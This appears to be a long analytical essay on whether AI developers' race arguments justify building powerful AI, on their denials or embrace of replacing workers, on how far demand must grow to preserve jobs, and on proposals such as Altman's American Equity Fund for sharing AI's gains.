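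The leading American executives talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call in September, and that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition for a deliberate pace. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also praise restraint, because it gains the most when its rivals hold back. Accepting inspections is better evidence of a developer's intentions than a statement on social media. Amodei also proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, so that others could check whether it was keeping its commitments, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

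The table also shows why "our rivals are racing" is not enough to justify racing for the public's sake. If the danger is moderate and B is racing, A loses 40 points of market share by quitting, but the expected harm to each developer falls by 10. A developer that says it races for the good of humanity therefore has to show that its presence makes the race safer, as Anthropic claims its own does.

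### When a careful company joins

Suppose companies A and B are equally likely to win, and each would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it won. A more careful company, C, then joins, and its chance of causing a disaster if it won would be only 4 percent. If all three are now equally likely to win and nobody changes speed, the overall risk falls from 10 to 8 percent.

But A and B now have another rival. If all three cut their testing and everyone's risk rises by half, to 15 percent for A and B and 6 percent for C, the overall risk becomes 12 percent, which is higher than before C joined, even though C is the most careful company in the race. In this example, C's entry lowers the overall risk only if the extra competition raises everyone's risk by less than a quarter.

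C could also make its rivals more careful. If A and B copied its methods and cut their own risk from 15 to 9 percent, the overall risk would return to 8 percent. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

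At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he gave another example. For about four years, Anthropic had paid a team to study the inner workings of AI models, though the work had no commercial value, and it published the results so that others could use them.

These examples make it plausible that Anthropic has influenced its competitors. They don't show how much safer the competitors became, or whether that outweighs how much Anthropic has sped up AI development. Amodei accepts this trade-off, writing that the race to the top works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

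The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top. He thinks this is a poor exchange because he considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can encourage better practices from second place. Amodei would answer that the leader has more influence, but the lead is worth having only if the good done by that extra influence outweighs the harm done by the extra speed.

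### An argument every developer can use

Google's rivals could say that Google should not be the first to build AGI. Musk could say the same about OpenAI, and an American company can say it about a Chinese one. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists the belief that a less scrupulous competitor would build AGI anyway among the reasons why the industry continues. Every developer can sincerely believe that it is the most careful, though at most one can be right. An outsider therefore learns little from hearing a company make the argument, and needs to compare what the companies do.

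Predicting that someone will build AI can also help make it come true. Altman made this prediction in 2015 and then co-founded a company to build AI. Google was already working on it, so he may well have been right without OpenAI's help. But OpenAI was itself one of the growing number of developers that it cited in 2023 as a reason nobody could stop superintelligence.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that no particular future for AI is inevitable. He says companies pursue profit, and regulation can change which uses of a technology are profitable. In the example, a fine of more than 30 points for racing would make both developers hold back when the danger is moderate. Karpf also notes that Anthropic is now winning the race that Amodei warns about.

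People can even use the argument against the caution it is supposed to protect. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Leavy (2026) used the fear of China to argue against Anthropic's plan in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Anyone who thinks staying ahead matters most can object to almost any delay, including time spent on safety tests.

Mowshowitz also criticised the January essay. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing" and rules out doing much about the danger because others will go ahead regardless. He regretted that Amodei had not even discussed preparing ways to slow down later, in case the world needed to.

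Mowshowitz also quoted another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic had said it should assume that AI might be very hard to make safe unless it had enough evidence to the contrary. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic was describing its own attitude in 2023, while Amodei was mainly discussing rules that governments might force on everyone. But if every developer keeps racing until the evidence is strong, it may come too late to help much.

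### Why a frightened company doesn't close

The economist Dean Baker (2026) suggests in *The Big Whine* that executives who think their products could be catastrophic should simply shut the company down. If a fertiliser company discovered that its product could give millions of people cancer, he argues, it should stop selling the fertiliser as well as warn its customers. Baker suspects that AI executives have other reasons for their warnings, such as winning protection from lawsuits, attracting investors and obtaining subsidies.

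If ten companies sold the same fertiliser and one closed, farmers could buy from the other nine, and just as many people might get cancer. Amodei sees AI the same way, because he expects others to build it nearly as fast. But "nearly" implies that closing would gain at least a little time. Closing a company worth many billions of dollars would also be far better evidence of fear than an essay. Amodei's January essay describes the money to be made from AI as a "trap". Quartz made a related criticism, writing that he is "also standing in it, collecting revenue".

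A company that closed would lose its influence over the others, and Amodei argues that it would also lose the means to study the dangers of advanced AI. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because trying to learn about these dangers from the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The best models are very expensive to train, so a company needs revenue if it wants to study models of its own.

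This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the best models, but they don't all have to work for the companies that build them. Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside every frontier developer. And if today's models are already good enough to learn from, researchers have less immediate need for more powerful ones. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants to use the time gained by slowing down to study how to make AI safe.

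The race argument gives a company a reason to build powerful AI, but not necessarily to sell systems that do people's jobs. Altman's original idea was a non-profit project whose technology would belong to the world. A government worried about China could pay for a military or scientific system without offering employers one that does accountants' work. Developers can answer that private companies have to earn their own funding. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers who want to do the same work with fewer people, and others who want to do more with the staff they have.

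Anthropic's paper on China comes closer to giving a reason for selling AI widely. It counts adoption at home and distribution abroad as parts of the competition, because a country with slightly worse models could still gain an advantage by using them better. But it also counts political stability during the economic transition as part of the competition, and mass unemployment could endanger that stability. A country can also adopt AI to help its workers do their jobs, not only to replace them.

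## Whether replacing workers is the aim: developers who deny it and developers who affirm it

A company could build powerful AI to cure diseases or to stay ahead of China without wanting to take anyone's job. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic deny that they aim to replace workers. A few people in the industry say openly that they want machines to do all human work.

A developer can expect its systems to put people out of work without wanting that to happen, just as a dentist knows that drilling may hurt but would gladly switch to a painless drill. This is a fair defence against a charge of malice, but it is less use to workers, who lose the same salary whether or not the developer intended it.

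### What OpenAI would leave to people

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company's plainest denial on 8 June in *Built for broad benefit* (2026): "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." Full automation, they wrote, would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect people to matter more as AI improves, because people will set its direction, weigh trade-offs and supply values and taste. They say a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing".

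Some developers compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. Pumps and appliances took over some of the hardest daily chores, and people decided how to use the time this saved. They think AI could do something similar for anyone with an idea. A woman who wants to start a small business may now need an accountant, a lawyer and a programmer before she can sell anything. With a good enough AI system, she could decide what to sell and leave the rest to the system. More people would then work on their own plans instead of someone else's.

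But nobody had paid those households to haul water, so they lost no income because of the pump, whereas accountants, lawyers and programmers lose customers who use AI instead.

Deciding what is worth doing may also take very few people. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 20 of them decide what it makes. If AI did the work of the other 980, people would still be in charge, as OpenAI promises. The 980 could still make decisions as customers, parents and voters, but nobody would pay them for it.

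Altman and Pachocki's denial is easy to believe, partly because the words "entirely" and "everything" mean that it rules out very little. OpenAI could automate 95 percent of all work without automating everything, and they name no occupation that it would decline to automate.

### Personal and humanist superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, accuses other developers of aiming to replace human workers, an aim OpenAI denies. In July 2025, he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that others in the industry hoped to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on a "dole". He named no company. He said Meta would give each person their own superintelligence to use as they liked.

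In August 2026, the head of Meta went further and raised the same question as the critics. In the company's *The Future is for Everyone*, he said he did not understand why anyone who believed AI would eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future".

Zuckerberg argues that AI will mainly invent things and that employment will grow over time. He thinks people have an infinite demand for new experiences, and points out that a generation ago nobody worked as an app developer or an electric vehicle technician. He expects each company to have fewer employees, but he expects there to be many more companies, including one-person studios that design toys, furniture or clothes. He doesn't treat this outcome as certain, and expects a much harder transition if laboratories that focus on automating office work take the lead.

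Zuckerberg also argues that computing power will be limited however capable AI becomes, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If AI can invent enormously valuable things, he reasons, it would make little sense to use that power on jobs people already do.

A shortage of computing protects a clerk's wage only while computing costs more than she does. Suppose an hour of computing is worth $500 when it helps design a drug and $30 when it does the clerk's work. If only one hour is available, the drug company gets it. But as developers build more data centres, there will be enough computing for clerical work as well as the best inventions. If the price drops to $5 an hour, the clerk's employer can save $25 an hour by using AI, and she could keep her job only by working for less than $5 an hour.

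Meta is working to end that scarcity. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, and an auction that would give paying users the lowest possible price. In May, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reported that Meta expected to invest at least $125 billion in AI during 2026 and had laid off nearly 8,000 employees. Meta can therefore spend heavily on AI while employing fewer people, whatever happens to jobs elsewhere. The layoffs don't prove that AI had taken over those employees' work, since a company may also cut its wage bill to pay for data centres.

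In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, rejects the idea of a race to AGI. He proposes systems with limited autonomy that each concentrate on a particular field, and promises that they would "support and grow human roles, not take them away". His main example is medicine, where he says Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20 percent for doctors.

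Specialised systems do have an advantage for workers. If AI transforms only medicine, a diagnostician who loses her job can look for work in another field, whereas a general system might reach that field too. But a narrow system can replace people within its own field as thoroughly as a general one. If software correctly diagnoses four times as many hard cases as a hospital's doctors, the hospital has a good reason to let the software diagnose. The doctors may keep their jobs because patients want to talk to them or because the law requires a doctor's signature, but neither reason depends on how the software is designed. Suleyman also plans a series of such systems, and each one would leave fewer fields to move to.

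He admits that competition could defeat his plan, because developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

### A company that wants to automate all work

Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, openly aims to fully automate the economy. It isn't a frontier developer, but according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, it works with leading AI laboratories that it declined to name, and its backers include Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that social media users attacked Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu when he announced the company in April 2025.

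The founders replied to such criticism with two essays that October. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) describe deciding between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them as a "false choice". For example, they say, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, so the number of cleaners limits the number of clean rooms, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They argue that the same is true of nearly every job, so systems that replace people will eventually outcompete systems that help people, and someone is bound to build the systems that replace them.

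They support this with the history of invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The world would have had telephones even if Bell had decided it was better off without them.

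Barnett and his co-founders also argue that societies give up a technology only when they have a good substitute. A country can do without nuclear power because it can burn coal or gas. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. They think AI is more like nuclear weapons, because any country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

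The history is good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely prevents an invention, but much weaker evidence about how fast employers will adopt the invention or what the law will let them do with it. The founders acknowledge that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology. A 15-year delay would be as good as a permanent ban for a 50-year-old accountant, who would be near retirement by then. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed course and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

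In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps to less than a person needs to survive. But they think most people would still be far better off, because people also receive income from investments, property and the state. They compare the change to the end of child labour, when machines made families rich enough that parents no longer needed their children's wages, and childhood became a time for school and play.

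They also draw a comparison with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, including pensions of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, all of humanity would be like the Qatari citizens, and machines would do the migrants' work.

The children could stop working because their parents supported them. Adults who lost their wages would also need support, which the founders expect governments to provide. They point out that social spending in developed countries has grown in about a century from less than 10 percent of the economy to between 15 and 35 percent. But during that century governments depended on workers, who paid taxes and could go on strike. A government that gets its money from machines might be less generous. Qatar's citizens live well because they have a claim to the country's wealth, while the migrants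 who do most of the work have little claim to it. A garment worker in a poor country, with no savings and no vote in the countries where AI companies pay taxes, would be worse off than either group. The founders concede that people without capital might starve, although they consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies.

They also calculate that if the American economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. The assumption about tax revenue is weak because the United States raises much of its federal revenue from taxes on wages, which by the founders' own account would collapse. Congress would have to replace those taxes with new ones on companies and capital before it could send out the money.

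Matthew Barnett has given a shorter defence. He told an interviewer that if society becomes much wealthier, "that just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". This is again the argument from total benefits, and it doesn't guarantee a share to people who lose their jobs. Still, Mechanize is more candid than most developers, because it says in its essays that it expects wages to collapse.

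### Musk's vegetable garden and Alibaba's 80 percent

Elon Musk presents the end of necessary work as a forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington in November 2025, he predicted that work would become optional, "like playing sports or a video game". He compared it to growing vegetables, which some people still do for enjoyment although they could buy them in a shop. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* quotes him as saying that it might take "10, 20 years or something like that".

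Musk's prediction that work will become optional doesn't show that he aims to replace workers, but his companies are developing the technology that could do it. He founded xAI, and he runs Tesla, which is developing humanoid robots of the kind his forecast depends on. His comparison to growing vegetables also leaves out how people would support themselves. Growing vegetables is optional for people who can afford to buy them. Work would be optional in the same sense only if people had another way to pay for food and rent, or if robots made both so cheap that people hardly needed money.

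Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, told analysts in February 2025 that the company's "first and foremost goal" was to pursue AGI, Fortune (2025) reported. On the same call, he described AGI as AI that can "replace or achieve 80% of human capabilities", according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Spending in Pursuit of AGI*. He explained its business value by noting that wages make up about half of the world's GDP.

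Seven months later Wu made a softer claim with the same percentage. He told software developers that the goal of AGI was to free people from 80 percent of routine work so that they could create and explore. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives the speech in English. Routine work is only part of all work, and if it makes up half, freeing people from 80 percent of it means automating 40 percent of the total. Wu also predicted that ten hours of work could yield ten or even a hundred times as much as before, and that new demand would follow, as it had after earlier technological revolutions.

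Wu is therefore less radical than Mechanize. He wants AI to take over a great deal of work, but he expects people to find more to do. The same technology was described to analysts in terms of wages and to developers in terms of freedom.

### How the forecasts changed in a year

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reported that he urged companies and governments to stop "sugarcoating" the danger. He repeated the warning in his January 2026 essay.

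A year after the Axios interview, Amodei sounded more hopeful. On stage with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase on 5 May 2026, he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, describes this as a very different way of thinking. Amodei was appealing to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that total coal use rose as steam engines burned coal more efficiently. Similarly, if AI lets lawyers do more in an hour, legal services become cheaper, and clients may buy so much more of them that lawyers have more work than before.

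Later that month Altman also changed his forecast. He told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Axios contrasted his remarks with a speech that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah gave at the Vatican the same week. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, saw "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". He said that supporting displaced workers would be a moral duty of historic proportions, and that nobody had a way to share the gains between rich and poor countries.

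Olah also said that commercial pressure, geopolitics, pride and ambition influence every frontier lab, even when its staff sincerely want to do the right thing. If he is right, a developer's good intentions are a poor predictor of how its products will affect jobs.

In June, Amodei said he had warned about job losses so that governments and companies could prepare, and that he wasn't trying to be a "prophet of doom". Anthropic (2026) took the same position in a policy framework published that month. "We are not seeking job displacement," the company wrote, but it added that some displacement might be an intrinsic consequence of the technology. This defence is more informative than OpenAI's because Anthropic admits that its technology may cause harm it doesn't intend, though it says it can't tell how much.

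The change was smaller than it looked. Amodei had already made the 90 percent argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, well before his warning. In May 2026 he repeated the reason for the warning, saying that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption". Altman admitted to being wrong about what had happened so far, which leaves open what will happen later. Anthropic's own head of economics pointed out in July 2026 that mass unemployment had not occurred, but Amodei's original forecast runs until May 2030, so this doesn't yet refute it.

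Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei either changed his mind because of new evidence or found it useful to sound more optimistic while Anthropic faced a lawsuit and difficult regulators. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei first made his hopeful argument before any of these pressures arose, so they can't explain why he believes it, though they may explain why he chose to emphasise it.

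### How much more people would have to buy

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduces the dispute over jobs to two questions: when AI will be able to do many tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. The 90 percent argument depends on the answers to both.

If AI does a share *s* of the work in a job, each unit of output needs only 1 − *s* as many human hours as before. To keep people working the same total hours, output must therefore grow by a factor of

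1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

When AI does half of the work, output has to double to keep the amount of human work the same. Output has to rise tenfold when AI does 90 percent and a hundredfold when it does 99 percent, and no amount of growth is enough when it does all of the work.

Computer scientists call the same formula Amdahl's law, which Amodei also mentioned. It limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. A lawyer who must still do a tenth of the work herself can produce at most ten times as much, even if the AI is instantaneous. She is still needed for that tenth, but whether she stays busy depends on how much work her clients want.

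Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours at $100 an hour. AI can do some of the work for $10 per hour of her time replaced. The law firm passes all the savings on to its clients.

| Share of work done by AI | Lawyer's hours per contract | Price of a contract | Contracts needed to fill ten hours | Clients' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 |
| 50% | 5 | $550 | 2 | $1,100 |
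| 90% | 1 | $190 | 10 | $1,900 |
| 99% | 0.1 | $109 | 100 | $10,900 |

At 90 percent, clients who used to buy one contract must buy ten and spend nearly twice as much in total. That is possible, since many small businesses go without a lawyer because they can't afford one. At 99 percent, they must buy a hundred contracts and spend almost eleven times as much. That is ten times as many contracts as at 90 percent, but the price of each has fallen only from $190 to $109, because most of it now pays for the AI.

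The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to prices. If it is 1, a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 1 percent, and total spending stays the same. That would be enough to keep the lawyer busy if AI cost nothing. With the AI costs in the table, the elasticity would have to be about 1.4 at 90 percent automation and about 2.1 at 99 percent. Demand for software might grow that much as prices fall, because people keep thinking of new uses for it, but demand for tax returns won't, because people need to file only a few each year.

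People who prepare tax returns could move to other work, so not every occupation has to grow tenfold. But if AI did 90 percent of the work in all occupations, the whole economy would have to grow tenfold to preserve everyone's hours. That would take about 78 years at 3 percent annual growth, and 24 years at 10 percent, the global growth rate that Suleyman says Microsoft's chief executive hopes for. Growing tenfold in five years, the outer limit of Amodei's 2025 warning, would require growth of 58 percent a year. Mechanize's founders call tenfold growth a conservative estimate, but it would preserve everyone's hours only if automation went no further than 90 percent, and they expect it to reach 100 percent.

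If output grew only fivefold, total working hours would fall by half. Everyone could work half as many hours, or half of all workers could lose their jobs. Employers, unions and governments could all influence which happens.

The figures may also be too pessimistic, because 90 percent of the tasks in a job may not take 90 percent of the time. If AI handles nine tasks out of ten but the tenth takes 40 percent of the working day, output has to grow by only two and a half times. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* cites James Manyika of Google, who explained why it is much easier to automate a task than a job, and Aaron Levie of the software company Box, who argued that the "last mile" of human labour will resist automation.

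Even if the total number of jobs doesn't fall, some people may lose theirs. Lichtenberg points out that cheaper legal services could be good for the partners in a large law firm but bad for first-year associates, because AI can do their document review. These associates are among the entry-level office workers Amodei warned about.

The comparison with coal also has a limit. Better steam engines made each tonne of coal more useful but still needed coal, just as AI that does 90 percent of a lawyer's work still needs the lawyer. Once AI can do the last 10 percent, it is more like a new fuel that replaces coal altogether, and the mines may close even if people use far more energy than before.

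### Whether OpenAI's denial fits its goals

The OpenAI plan that rejects automating everything also repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The plan doesn't define AGI, but OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could build such systems without automating everything, because "most" is less than "everything" and a system that can do a job need not be used for it. But OpenAI sells its systems to employers, who will decide whether to use them that way. If "most" means just over half, and employers automate all of that work, the economy would have to roughly double for people to keep their current hours. If it means 99 percent, the plan's denial would still be true but would give workers almost no reassurance.

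OpenAI's first listed goal, to build an automated AI researcher, is harder to reconcile with the denial. Altman and Pachocki want this system to "increasingly automate the research process itself". They think that by March 2028 AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They argue that making AI safe is a difficult research problem, and that people will need AI's help to solve it quickly.

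A system that can do research would take over much of the role that OpenAI wants to keep for people, because much of research consists of deciding what is worth doing. A scientist chooses which ideas to test, notices odd results and judges whether to pursue them. People would still choose the overall goals, but that takes fewer people. Suppose five people in a laboratory of 100 set its goals and the other 95 carry out the research. If AI did the work of the 95, the laboratory would have to pursue 20 times as many goals to give all 100 people a job setting them. Each goal needs experiments, which in AI research require expensive computing power.

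An automated researcher would also affect people outside the laboratory. OpenAI expects that within a few years, AI that does AI research will determine the pace of progress. Faster progress would shorten the time between AI that does 90 percent of a job and AI that does 99 percent, and the economy needs that time to create new work.

OpenAI could reply that its staff will stay in charge of the automated researcher, and that people should stay in charge of AI everywhere else. Altman said in November 2026 that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future" (Mills, 2026, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, likewise rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Amodei is more willing to let AI decide. He has said people will want to hand over some safety-critical decisions to AI, though he also thinks people should stay in charge in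 many cases, even if they decide less well.

Competition makes that last wish hard to fulfil. If an AI system chooses products better than managers do, a company that follows the system's advice will sell more than one whose managers overrule it. Employers would then have the same reason to hand over decisions as they had to hand over tasks. Even if OpenAI designs its systems to take instructions from people, it can't make its customers keep employing people to give those instructions.

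## The third answer: warn people and share the gains

A developer can't make its customers keep their staff, but it can warn people about job losses and argue that they should share in the gains. Dario Amodei has made this case more fully than anyone else at a frontier developer. He accepts much of what critics say about lost livelihoods, so his case depends on whether anyone will keep the promise to share the gains.

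### What Amodei and Hassabis said at Davos

In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, appeared at Davos to discuss "The Day After AGI". According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, said that AI had not yet had a discernible effect on the labour market. She asked Hassabis whether new jobs would replace the old ones, as economists have usually argued.

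He thought they would for about the next five years. He expected AI to begin affecting internships and junior jobs during 2026, but also to create more valuable and perhaps more meaningful work. He would tell undergraduates to become extremely good at using AI tools, which might serve them better than a traditional internship. This is sensible advice for one student, but it may not help graduates as a group. If a company needs five graduates where it used to need ten, skill with AI may decide who gets hired without increasing the number of jobs.

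Amodei stood by his forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years. He said he could foresee Anthropic itself needing fewer junior and, later, mid-level staff. He accepted that workers had adapted before, moving from farms to factories and then to offices, but feared that AI would improve fast enough to "overwhelm our ability to adapt".

Hassabis called the period after AGI "uncharted territory". He was surprised that so few economists were studying it, and he didn't know whether the right institutions existed to distribute the new wealth fairly. He put AGI five to ten years away, which he said wasn't a lot of time to prepare, and by October he expected it in two to three years.

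Both men wanted more time. Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might help society get this right, but said slowing down would need coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline. When Minton Beddoes told him he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

### The duty to warn

In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei called being open about the risks "my duty as an AI leader". He rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI just needs better marketing. He argued that people worry because the risks are real, and that their concern is democratic accountability "working as it should".

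The best argument for this duty is that developers see what new systems can do before anyone else does, while governments need years to change a tax or build a benefits system. A company that kept quiet to protect its reputation would leave governments less time to prepare. Honest warnings also give voters a reason to demand rules that the company may not like.

But a developer that warns people about a danger it is helping to create also has to explain why it is creating it, just as a dam manager who warns a town that he is about to open the gates has to explain why. Amodei's answer is that others will build the technology anyway, which is the race argument again. Warning people therefore can't by itself justify building the technology, though a developer that warns people is better than one that doesn't.

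Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, adds that *The Adolescence of Technology* is also a marketing message, because its safety advice fits Anthropic's brand. He doesn't accuse Amodei of insincerity. The job forecasts could also work as marketing, since an employer who hears that AI may do half of entry-level office work might consider buying it.

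### Remedies to buy time

*The Adolescence of Technology* repeats Amodei's earlier suggestion that the economy could grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, which would make it 2.6 to 6.2 times as large after ten years. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei calls this growth "a double-edged sword" and asks what would become of most people in such an economy. He worries about lost jobs and concentrated economic power.

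He bets "pretty strongly" against the labour market recovering as it did after earlier inventions. AI is improving faster than those inventions did, it covers a much broader range of mental work, and it can fill in the gaps in its own abilities. He also doubts that comparative advantage would protect wages. He argues that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make it pointless to trade with them. For example, an hour of a person's work might still be worth $5, but nobody would buy it if arranging and checking the work cost $6.

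His remedies begin with better data on job losses. AI companies could also steer customers towards doing more with the same staff, and employers could find new roles for people instead of dismissing them. He suggests that in the long run, rich companies might keep paying people whose work no longer has economic value in the usual sense. Kahn reports that Anthropic is considering several options for its own staff. A company whose profits soar because of AI might be able to afford such payments, but a small translation agency that loses its clients would not.

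Amodei thinks a problem this large will ultimately require government intervention, most obviously progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies in particular. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a good version of the tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He describes all of these measures as ways to buy time.

### Who would pay, and how much

Some proposals for sharing the gains are much more detailed than others. Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) described an American Equity Fund before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced a policy paper that calls for a Public Wealth Fund. Anthropic published its economic policy framework in June 2026. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income", according to Fore's *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (2026).

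| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | How much | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund | Large companies and landowners | Every American citizen over 18 | About $13,500 a year after ten years | Nothing, unless Congress passes a law |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided, but partly AI companies | Every American citizen | No figure | Nothing |
| Anthropic's ideas for extreme unemployment | Undecided, but possibly investors, consumers or AI companies | Undecided, but possibly everyone | No figure | A statement that it will pay its "fair share" |
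| Musk's universal high income | No payer named | Everyone, as the name implies | "High" | Nothing |

### Altman's fund in numbers

Altman proposed that companies above a certain size should hand over 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares, and that landowners should pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in dollars. He put the value of American companies at about $50 trillion and that of private land at about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double within ten years, and that the tax itself would reduce their value by 15 percent. Divided among 250 million adults, the annual payment is

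2.5% × 85% × 2 × $80 trillion ÷ 250 million = $13,600,

which Altman rounds to about $13,500. By the same calculation, roughly $8,500 would come from companies, as shares, and $5,100 from landowners.

Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year. At half that rate, 3.6 percent, values would rise by 42 percent over the decade.

| Annual growth in value | Taxable value after ten years | Revenue per year | Payment per adult |
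|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | $136 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $13,600 |
| 3.6% | $97 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $9,700 |
| None | $68 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $6,800 |

Halving the growth rate cuts the payment by less than a third, because half of the original payment comes from taxing wealth that already existed in 2021. The fund could therefore have paid people something even if AI had fallen short of expectations.

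Slow growth would do more harm by delaying the payments. To make the plan politically feasible, Altman suggested phasing in the tax and reaching the full 2.5 percent only once GDP had risen by half. Reaching that point in ten years would require growth of 4.1 percent a year. He noted that the previous 50 percent rise had taken 13 years. At half that pace, the next would take about 26. Altman expected AI to make growth extremely rapid, but it might take people's jobs before it makes the economy much larger, and the payments would then still be small when people needed them most.

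Even the full $13,500 payment would replace only 27 percent of a $50,000 salary. Altman answers that AI will make goods and services much cheaper. He asks readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. After ten years, the same payment would buy as much as $432,000 does now. Altman uses that rate as a slogan and leaves it out of his calculation, but it shows that the fund's value to a jobless family depends far more on prices than on the tax rate.

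Housing is a problem for this answer. Altman says robots could cheaply build a house "on land you already own", but he also expects land to double in value within a decade. Someone who owns no land would still face a high price for the plot. A homeowner whose land was worth $200,000 would owe $5,000 a year in tax, nearly all of the cash part of one adult's payment.

Shareholders would be the other main payers. Each year's new shares would dilute their stake by 2.5 percent, so after ten years about 22 percent of every large company would have passed to the public. Fore gives OpenAI's valuation as $750 billion in January 2026. At that value, Altman's tax would take almost $19 billion in OpenAI shares every year, though he would have let private companies postpone payment until they went public.

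### OpenAI's later and vaguer version

OpenAI's 2026 paper doesn't commit to Altman's tax. Fortune (2026) described the paper's proposed wealth fund as partly seeded by AI companies. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, welcomes the idea but notes that the paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to fill the fund. According to The Decoder, the paper also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners, taxes on companies' AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay.

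OpenAI called these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The only funding it offered was fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

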